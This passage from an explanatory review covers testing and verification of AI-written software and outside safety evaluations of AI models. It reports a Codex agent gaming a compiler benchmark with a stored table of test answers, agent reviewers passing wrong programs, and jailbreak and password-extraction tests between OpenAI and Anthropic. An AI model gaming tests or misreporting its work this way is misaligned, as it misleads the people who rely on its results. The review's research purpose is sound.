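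*SpecBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks with visible and held-out tests, also tested Claude's compiler. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the tests of single features but 83.3 per cent of the held-out tests, which combine features. Carlini's agents built the compiler without using either suite, so tuning to the visible tests can't explain the difference. The held-out tests may have been harder. SpecBench also found that the compiler accepted invalid C programs, a fault that can be detected only with deliberately invalid programs like those in the old Ada suite.

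None of these output tests measured speed. In *CCC vs GCC*, the database program SQLite gave correct answers when built with Claude's compiler, but took just over two hours to do what a GCC build without optimisations did in about ten seconds. Carlini had warned that the compiler produced inefficient code and wasn't ready to replace an established one.

### A proved compression program

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than one gigabyte: if the program compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it returns exactly the original.

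*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The tester removed the proofs and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and nearly 106 million executions. The fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it led to the discovery of two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

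One bug was in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP archive records each file's compressed size, and the reader used that number without checking it. A 156-byte archive could list a file as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary "unzip" program first compares the listed size with the size of the archive.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n is the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wraps around, as a car's odometer does, and comes out as 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up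 to that point, so it may have affected many programs besides lean-zip.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is encouraging but supports the compression theorem only indirectly. They checked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents many of those even in programs without a theorem. A decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes could have passed. The theorem rules out that failure for data that lean-zip compressed itself, but it would also be true of a "compressor" that left its input unchanged. Exchanging files with other programs requires a further guarantee that lean-zip follows the published format.

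### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen makes cryptographic software with machine-checked proofs. Its library libcrux implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers. In November 2025, someone discovered that libcrux gave wrong outputs on certain platforms without warning. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that the error caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

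Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a security consultancy that has since criticised Cryspen in a series of articles. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had fixed the bug quietly and that outsiders had to file the security advisory. It also reported five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse numbers that the encryption must use only once.

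In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's Bhargavan (2026) replied that proofs had never covered the whole library. He had introduced the platform bug himself, in fallback code for processors that lack a particular instruction, and the modern Arm machines he tested on never ran that code. Another reported bug was in an unverified wrapper around verified code. He wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code."

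He also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers had twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs when they ran the library on platforms the developers had not tested. Those bugs were in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code, compared with about 135,000 lines generated from the verified part.

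Symbolic responded with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which lists three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. One concerns a step that restores a number y after the algorithm has rounded it to d bits. The standard multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and rounds down:

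Standard: ⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

For y = 0 and d = 1, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The number 1,664 is correct in the neighbouring compression formula, which divides by 3,329, so somebody probably copied it from there. Another formula in the specification left out a conversion step during encryption. The third error was a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

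Symbolic acknowledged that the running code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. A prover that compared the two should therefore have reported a mismatch. Symbolic says the prover never did because Cryspen's build settings made it accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The settings also skipped the module containing the false lemma, because its proofs were slow to check, and no automated process ever ran them. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

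None of these three errors produced a wrong output, so they don't contradict Bhargavan if "verified code" means only the code that runs. If the phrase also covers the specifications and proofs, Symbolic is right that those contained bugs. Symbolic's complaint about the documentation is more serious. A module whose proof nobody has checked is unverified, even if its code is correct, and a customer who trusted the status table would have thought the proofs covered more than they did. Bhargavan's article doesn't address the three errors because he wrote it before Symbolic published them, but it does say that Cryspen had begun making its documentation more precise.

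Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports two places where the running code for ML-DSA broke the standard, and a wrong description of a processor operation that invalidated the proofs relying on it. CompCert's proof had a similar weakness in its model of the PowerPC processor. By Kobeissi's count, nine of 13 vulnerabilities were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but says the two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and how regularly they run the proofs.

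Kobeissi then examined Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's code into a form the prover can read. In *Verification Facade* (2026), he argues that its proofs cover less than they appear to. Bhargavan had already named Hax among the components users have to trust.

It mattered that Symbolic was free to publish bad news. Symbolic says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted the same fixes a few days later. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and to be patient while Cryspen investigated. Symbolic sells security reviews, so it benefits from finding dramatic faults. Readers can check the technical points without trusting either company, because the code, specifications and build settings are public, and anyone can put y = 0 into the formula.

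### Where the defects were

Researchers had seen similar failures before AI agents wrote proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three proved systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where the verified code met unverified code. They then built a testing tool for those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

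The defects from 2026 fall into similar groups:

| Defect | Where it was | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrodoKEM packed two bits at every size | Specification (missing requirement) | Known-answer tests for larger sizes |
| SSH key formula had two fields swapped | Specification (missing requirement) | Connection to OpenSSH |
| Wrong formulas for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in libcrux | Specification | Outside review |
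| Claude's compiler could not find headers | Environment | Users with newer Linux installations |
| libcrux gave wrong outputs on some platforms | Unverified surrounding code, in an untested environment | Use on those platforms |
| Message counter in a Cryspen library could restart | Unverified surrounding code | Outside review |
| lean-zip trusted a false file size | Unverified surrounding code | Fuzzing |
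| Claude's compiler mishandled unsigned numbers | Unverified code (the compiler had no proof) | Random test programs |
| Lean reserved too little memory | Toolchain | Fuzzing |
| libcrux's build accepted a false lemma | Toolchain (build settings) | Outside review |

No single kind of outside test would have found all of these errors. Known-answer tests can't detect a wrong specification if the running code is right, and the libcrux errors were found only when somebody compared the specification with the standard. Reading the SSH specification would have helped less, because the important line was missing. Interoperability tests found the SSH error on the first encrypted packet.

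None of the reports describes code that violated a property a prover had actually checked, which is what one would expect if the provers work. An outside tester with limited time should therefore probably start with the parts that the proofs don't cover. In libcrux, identifying those parts was a large share of the work.

### How common such defects are

Case reports can't establish how often proved or AI-written software contains such defects, partly because people who look for bugs in proved software seldom write an article when they find none. Philipp chose the FrodoKEM and SSH mistakes to illustrate the limits of proof, so two defects in 75,900 lines is not a defect rate. Kobeissi's nine out of 13 doesn't show that unverified code is more than twice as risky, because the split depends on how much code of each kind there was and how closely he examined each.

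To estimate a failure rate, researchers must choose the programs before they know which will fail, and test them all the same way. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, did this on a small scale. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals, without access to the original code, and fuzzed both the new versions and the latest human-written ones. They found five distinct failures in the AI-written programs and 19 in the human-written ones. The AI-written programs had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang.

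The agents worked under close human supervision, with separate stages for design, coding and review, so less careful projects may do worse. The programs also had no proofs. The fuzzers recorded only crashes and hangs, so the comparison doesn't measure how often programs run normally but produce the wrong answer, as the FrodoKEM encoder did.

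## Experiments that set a builder's own tests against hidden ones

Coding agents usually stop when the tests they can see have passed. Researchers measure how often the resulting code is still wrong by giving agents a fixed set of tasks and running hidden tests on their submissions. Some experiments also measure how often the hidden tests are wrong.

### Programs that passed the visible tests

In an early experiment, *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) took 449 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. They had a language model write a fix for each request and, separately, a test based on the same request. The tests written by the projects' own developers served as the hidden suite. The experiment used two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the model's own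 test, but 50 of those (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33 per cent).

In one case, the web framework Django displayed stored data with single quotes instead of double quotes. The model revised its fix until it passed the model's own test, which tried one ordinary value. The revised code showed an "empty" placeholder for any value that couldn't be converted to the required format, but the developers' test expected such values to appear as plain text.

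Revising code to satisfy the model's tests helped less than it seemed to. With Claude, 22 more fixes passed the model's tests after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. When the researchers hid the test and other hints and told the model only whether its fix had passed, 14 more fixes passed, but eight of them failed the hidden tests. Showing the model the developers' real tests cut the failure rate to 5.8 per cent, but left only the tests for existing behaviour held out. Ahmed and colleagues did not work out how many failures came from weak fixes and how many from weak tests.

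*SpecBench* sets much larger tasks. Agents build 30 systems from scratch, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. Agents are told in the specification that users will combine features, and the reference version of each system passes both suites.

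The agents included OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and several open-weight models. They scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but often much lower on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the software around it chose which draft to improve.

The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. A typical run had a smaller gap, and code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones.

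Weaker models had larger gaps, and a small model can do worse still. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) collected 222 small tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for itself while working on other tasks. On held-out tests of what each tool was supposed to do, 215 never gave a correct answer. The agents still completed about a third of their tasks, and nothing in those sessions tested the tools themselves.

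### Gaming or unfinished work

*SpecBench* calls its gap "reward hacking", which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In one case that clearly fits, Codex was asked to write a C compiler, but it ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search software discarded the real compiler because the fake one scored higher on the visible tests.

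Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. That looks like unfinished work, and the agents had little time for a system of 50,000 lines. Each step was limited to ten minutes (20 for compilers), and runs typically lasted two to four hours.

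The researchers then added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the database task this reduced the gap from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had not noticed the omission. The database had only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because the agents couldn't get the combinations right even when they could see the tests. A gap can also come from a kind of test that the visible suite lacks, as with Claude's C compiler, where almost all of the gap came from held-out tests that used invalid programs.

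Gaming and unfinished work equally mislead a customer who relies on the visible score, but they need different remedies. Keeping tests secret prevents an agent from passing them with a lookup table. Unfinished work calls for more varied tests, some of which the agent may benefit from seeing.

Asking agents to watch for their own gaming is less dependable. In an earlier version of the *SpecBench* study, agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics processors. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the routine ran faster by itself but did not speed up the training job that used it. The researchers counted all these cases as hacking, although some may have been real improvements that made no difference to the larger job. Asking the agent to review its work after each improvement reduced the hacking rate from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the rate rose from 44.1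 to 64.8 per cent after the same request.

### What a second tester caught

Sion and April found no evaluation gap. Their builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to write three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, each with ten written requirements. The builder received the specification and a small visible test suite, wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. In all 15 runs, five per service, the program also passed the held-out suite.

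Because there were no faulty programs to examine, the comparison between testers uses 46 deliberately inserted faults. Each is a small edit to a correct program, and the edited program still passes the visible suite but fails the held-out one. Sion and April wrote 14 of the faults, and two models from other companies, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the rest. The fresh testers were new conversations with no access to the builder's reasoning or tests.

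| Who wrote the tests | What the tester saw | Seeded faults caught | Tests that were false oracles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Specification, visible tests and its own program | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Fresh Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Fresh Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Specification and program together | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Fresh Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Specification first, program later | 95.4% | 0.7% |
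| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, program later | 85.1% | 2.3% |

Sion and April registered their main comparisons before running the study. The 95.4 per cent tester did better than the builder's own tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). The advantage came from the booking and document services. On equipment loans, every Claude tester caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

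The builder's tests and the fresh tester's differed on faults in behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, a payment request carries a label so that a customer who retries does not pay twice. The label has to belong to the user, not to one login session, and the builder programmed this correctly every time. If a later change had tied the label to the session, the builder's tests would have missed it. The fresh tester caught this fault and a similar one in six of ten chances.

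Some of the advantage may come from extra work rather than a fresh start. Testers who saw the program also received up to six altered versions of it that their tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. Neither the builder nor the tester that saw only the specification had this help, so that tester's 90.6 per cent is probably the fairer comparison.

The study's test harness, the software that runs the tests, was also faulty. It called every test without arguments, so any test designed to run on a list of inputs crashed, even on a correct program. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April counted as invalid. They noticed the problem only after the experiment, although one builder had already diagnosed it and refused to change its code. Invalid tests did not count towards the faults caught, so the defect made the fresh testers look slightly worse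 than they were. When Sion and April ran those tests properly, the conclusions held. The best fresh tester caught 221 of a possible 230 faults over the five runs, compared with 200 for GPT-5.5 and 196 for the builder.

A tester from another company might still help, despite GPT-5.5's result. GPT-5.5 may simply be weaker at this task than Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it used only about half as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the Claude tester with the same instructions. To separate skill from diversity, GPT-5.5 would also have to build programs, and both models would have to test both sets. If Claude were the better tester of both, the reason would probably be skill, but if each model were better at testing the other's work, that would be evidence for diversity. These runs also did not test the main argument for using a different model, which is that it might not share the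 builder's misreading of the specification, because the builder did not misread anything.

Agents can write good tests for behaviour they have in mind. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, Leith (2026) took 298 tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written while developing a real tool. He undid the code change that came with each test and checked whether the test then failed. It did in 96.6 per cent of cases, compared with 97.7 per cent for mostly human-written tests in Django and 95.4 per cent in Pandas, a data-analysis library. But he undid only changes for which a test existed, so the experiment can't detect behaviour nobody thought to test.

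### Twenty requests in a row

Programmers usually build on earlier work, so an unnoticed mistake can affect later changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 changes. Language models turned each change into a written request, and the tests that the projects' developers had added for that change became the hidden tests. The agent receives the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and continues from the code it wrote for earlier requests. Nobody tells it whether it has succeeded. It completes a chain if the final code passes every hidden test.

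Ten models completed about 95 per cent of requests that they attempted one at a time, but only 51 per cent of chains on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 worst, with 39 per cent. Small failure rates add up over a chain. On code with no earlier mistakes, the models failed about 3 to 6 per cent of requests. If those rates stay constant, the share of chains with no mistake anywhere is between

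0.97²⁰ ≈ 54 per cent and 0.94²⁰ ≈ 29 per cent

The observed figures ranged from 56 to 28 per cent. A higher share of chains counted as complete because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes by the end.

Mistakes in the agent's code also made later mistakes more likely. When Cuadron and Gupta compared three of the models' attempts at the same requests, the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher on the agent's faulty code than on the developers' code.

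When an agent's own tests all passed just before submission, a customer had almost no more reason to expect the work to pass the hidden tests. Agents ran tests on 97 per cent of requests. After a run in which everything passed, they still failed the hidden tests 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.6 per cent overall. This implies a failure rate of only about 9 per cent without such a run. The agents' tests may still have been useful, because an agent may already have fixed whatever its tests could detect.

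In one example, GPT-5.6 was asked to add three shortcuts to cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Each shortcut could set up a command by itself. In a new conversation, the agent was then asked for a way to combine them. It saw that the shortcuts had only just been added, concluded that it had no older behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them so that two no longer worked alone. All 41 relevant tests in the project passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed. In a normal project, the developers' tests for the previous request would have stayed in the code for the agent to run. In a separate comparison, keeping such tests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for two models.

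Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agent limited feedback from the hidden tests. After each failed request, it received one message that verification had failed, with no details, and had one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 per cent, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 points. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which something that worked later broke, by 3 to 9 points. The 59 per cent is also no longer a pure held-out score, because the same hidden tests produced both the messages and the final result.

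In a related experiment, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30 per cent of mistakes after one bare message that didn't name the failing tests, and between 54 and 59 per cent after eight rounds of the same message. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of bare messages. Outside testers who mainly want working software therefore have a reason to give details.

Reviews by other agents were a poor substitute for the hidden tests. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished programs, half of them wrong, and their verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time. The four Claude models and three others accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. These were hard cases, since the agent that wrote each wrong program had already accepted it.

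The reviews also provide evidence on whether the checker should be a different model. The GPT models accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52 per cent of other models' wrong programs. But they were also much more likely to accept their own correct programs. They were more lenient towards their own work, but only slightly worse at telling which of their programs were correct.

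### When the second set of tests is wrong

An outside suite can contain mistakes. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 291 tasks, each with one requirement, the project's code and an implementation of the requirement. The agents had to write checks and inputs to run them on. The researchers ran the checks on a correct implementation, one that violated the requirement, and at least one valid alternative that differed only in ways the requirement allows. They called a set of checks faithful if it rejected the violation and accepted the other implementations.

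| Model | Caught the violation | Rejected a correct program | Faithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored well above GLM-5.3 on a benchmark that counted only the violations caught, although GLM-5.3's checks were faithful slightly more often. The tasks were harder than average because the researchers kept only violations that the projects' existing tests had missed.

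The agents' checks tended to copy the implementation they were shown. Zhong and colleagues replaced the correct implementation with the faulty one on 100 of the tasks. Although the agents had instructions to follow the specification and not the code, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Their checks rejected the correct program on 12 to 41 per cent of tasks, compared with 0 to 15 per cent before the replacement. When a check failed on the code they were shown, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always attributed the failure to the check. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed it to the code, so they still caught most violations but also raised more false alarms.

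In Sion and April's study, by contrast, a tester that could read the program caught slightly more faults than one that saw only the specification, and wrote fewer false oracles. The program was correct, so copying its behavior did no harm. An outside tester doesn't know in advance whether the code is correct, so it has good reason to write at least some tests before looking at the code.

The studies give very different rates for wrong tests, partly because they count different things. Sion and April counted individual tests and found that about 1 or 2 per cent were false oracles. Cuadron and Gupta counted whole suites that four models had written from a specification alone. The human developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56 per cent of those suites. Some of the others didn't run at all, but many must have required something that the developers' code did not do. Even if only one test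 in 100 is wrong, about 40 per cent of 50-test suites will contain at least one wrong test, assuming the errors are independent.

Incorrect tests matter if a single failure blocks a release. In Sion and April's study, the best fresh tester's suite blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in eight after they fixed the harness. Most of the incorrect tests required behaviour that the specification left open. For example, some required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer can't encode.

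Making tests more lenient doesn't solve the problem. Correct code passed 56 per cent of Claude Fable 5's suites, the highest rate among the four models whose suites Cuadron and Gupta examined, but those suites caught only 13 per cent of wrong programs. GLM-5.2's suites caught 84 per cent, and correct code passed 42 per cent of them. The figures for wrong programs are rough because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

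As one remedy, Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the violation. The agents' checks then caught about two-thirds of the violations GPT-5.6 Sol had missed and half of those GLM-5.3 had missed, but only about a quarter of those the other two models had missed. New inputs couldn't reduce false alarms, which came from the checks themselves. Allowing agents 80 steps instead of 30 helped the two open-weight models finish more of their checks, but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

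Another remedy, used by Sion and April, is to let the builder reject any failure report that contradicts the specification. In their experiment, no correct program became wrong because of a bad test. Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of false alarms by randomly telling agents that correct work had failed. About 98 per cent of the needless repairs left the program working. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of having a verdict. However, these alarms gave no details. A false alarm that specifies a wrong requirement may do more harm, because the agent might change its code to meet it.

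Testers can also check their tests on programs they trust. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote reference tools by hand, they found two test entries that no program could pass. After they repaired those entries, the reference tools passed all 16 suites. Zhong and colleagues' valid alternatives are a stronger check, because a single reference program can't reveal a test that wrongly requires that program's own quirks.

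Even careful checking leaves some bad tests. Cuadron and Gupta made sure the developers' code passed every hidden test, and had models from three companies compare each request with its tests. Agents then failed 4,787 requests, and a model acting as a judge attributed 795 of those failures (17 per cent) to tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No person checked those judgements, so the figure is only a rough guide.

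### Why the results differ

The four studies that ran hidden tests on agents' code differ in several ways at once, so no single factor explains their results.

| Study | Size of task | Strongest models | Failures on hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed and colleagues | One bug report or feature request | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% of fixes that had passed a generated test |
| *SpecBench* | A system of 1,500 to 110,000 lines | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex | Gaps of up to 100 points |
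| Sion and April | A service with ten requirements | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None in 15 runs |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Twenty requests in a row | Claude Opus 5.5 | First failure at 3–6% of requests |

Sion and April's result does not necessarily conflict with the others. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 15 runs with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. The runs also covered only three services, so they are weaker evidence than 15 different tasks would be. The study shows that large gaps are not inevitable, but it does not rule out a failure rate like the one Cuadron and Gupta measured.

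*SpecBench* provides the best evidence that task size matters, since it gave the same agents large and small tasks. But its time limits did not grow in proportion to the code, so the large tasks were also more rushed. *SpecBench* measures the gap by the share of tests that a program passes, so failing one held-out test in 100 adds only one point. Sion and April instead count whole programs, so they would count the same program as a failure.

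The builder's strength also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 first failed at about 3 per cent of requests in the chains, half the rate of Claude Opus 4.8, which came out four months earlier. But Opus 5.5 completed only two-thirds of the chains.

Precise specifications remove another source of apparent failures. After a pilot, Sion and April rewrote one service's specification to spell out four subtle interactions, and the held-out tests for that service covered only behaviour that the specification settled. In a separate trial on 20 short programming exercises, the only gap they found came from a hidden test that required behaviour the exercise had not specified. Some of the gap in other studies probably has the same cause, and that part would reflect mistakes by the testers rather than the agents.

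How useful a second tester appears depends most on whether the faults are seeded or natural. Sion and April's best tester caught 95 per cent of seeded faults, which are small changes to a program that otherwise works. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could also write and run tests, but those tests failed a wrong program and passed its correct counterpart in only 2 to 13 per cent of pairs. These natural faults had already survived the author's own testing, and many broke behaviour that came from an earlier request. Littlewood and colleagues' model of repeated testing predicts this kind of difference. The 95 per cent therefore probably overestimates the share of a builder's missed mistakes that a fresh tester would catch.

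## Outside evaluations of AI models beside the developers' own

Outsiders who want to test an AI model before its release have to ask the developer for access, and the developer has usually run its own tests already. Developers publish most of their results in a system card, a report released with a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outsiders supplied the rest, and what their results show depends on what they did.

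### Four kinds of outside work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Epoch AI both used their own tests to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview before its release in 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. A test like this adds new inputs and a new way to judge the answers. The model could not have read the answers because the research was unpublished, but five insights is a very small sample.

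Some outside evaluators rerun a test the developer has already used. This adds no new inputs and repeats any errors in the answer key. But it can expose a mistake in how the developer ran the test, or a difference between the model the developer tested and the one it sells.

Testing safeguards differs from running a fixed set of tests because the tester changes the attack after each failure. Safeguards include a model's trained refusals, filters that scan the conversation, and bans on abusive accounts. An attack that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Whether safeguards will stop determined criminals depends on the best attack anyone will find, so a pass rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that they will.

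An outsider can also review the developer's argument without running any tests. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's terms, more tests of the same kind don't reduce the chance that the argument's assumptions are false. A reviewer looks for those false assumptions directly. According to METR's *Updates*, METR has also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It recommended changes to the experiments and published what OpenAI did in response.

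The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, gives three reasons for inviting outsiders to assess models: they can confirm a developer's claims, use independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that they protect against blind spots. An outsider who reruns the developer's tests is mostly confirming its claims. Finding blind spots requires new tests, new attacks or a critical reader.

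### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Newer models have since replaced all six. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public API, but each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

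In one test, OpenAI put a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when simulated users tried over several messages to talk a model out of its instructions, but worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. On hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

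OpenAI warned that some of these comparisons were uneven because its staff had developed the multi-message attacks by trying them on particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same messages to Claude. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10 per cent of all possible attacks, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the attacks that work on the first model, that model will fail every test and the second will fail 10 per cent of them. Such selection may partly explain Claude's lead over o3.

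Grading was a problem too. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about level once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. The factual questions had correct answers, but the companies had no agreed way to score a refusal. For example, model A might refuse 70 of 100 questions, answer 12 correctly and get 18 wrong, while model B might refuse 10, answer 40 correctly and get 50 wrong. Model B gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so which model is better depends on who is asking and how much a wrong answer would harm them.

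PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models, or better. Anthropic's main criticism concerned OpenAI's general chat models, and VentureBeat names GPT-4.1 as one that was susceptible to misuse. Because a company has a reason to make a competitor look bad, the favourable results are more convincing than they would be from a friendly evaluator.

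Anthropic's evaluation mostly confirmed what OpenAI already believed about its models. OpenAI said it had found similar strengths in its reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), and that the weaknesses matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic mainly added scenarios that OpenAI had not concentrated on, such as whether a model would turn whistleblower. OpenAI said the tests were deliberately difficult and should not be read as estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, which neither company was trying to measure.

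### o3 and the FrontierMath score

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved just over 25 per cent of the problems, when no other model had solved more than 2 per cent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored about 10 per cent in Epoch's own test.

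The difference of 15 percentage points between OpenAI's score and Epoch's is too large to be explained by chance. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. If both sets were random draws from the same pool, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points.

But several ordinary differences between the two tests could explain it. One is that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark in December, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI also said, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 (snapshots saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. A result for "o3" could refer to any of these versions.

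OpenAI had also reported its highest figure for a setting that let the model do a great deal of computing on each problem. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving any problem at each attempt, and can recognise a correct solution when it finds one. With one attempt it scores 10 per cent. With three it scores

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

Real models are worse than this at recognising their own correct answers, and their attempts are not independent, so they need more computation for the same gain. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure for o3 that matched Epoch's.

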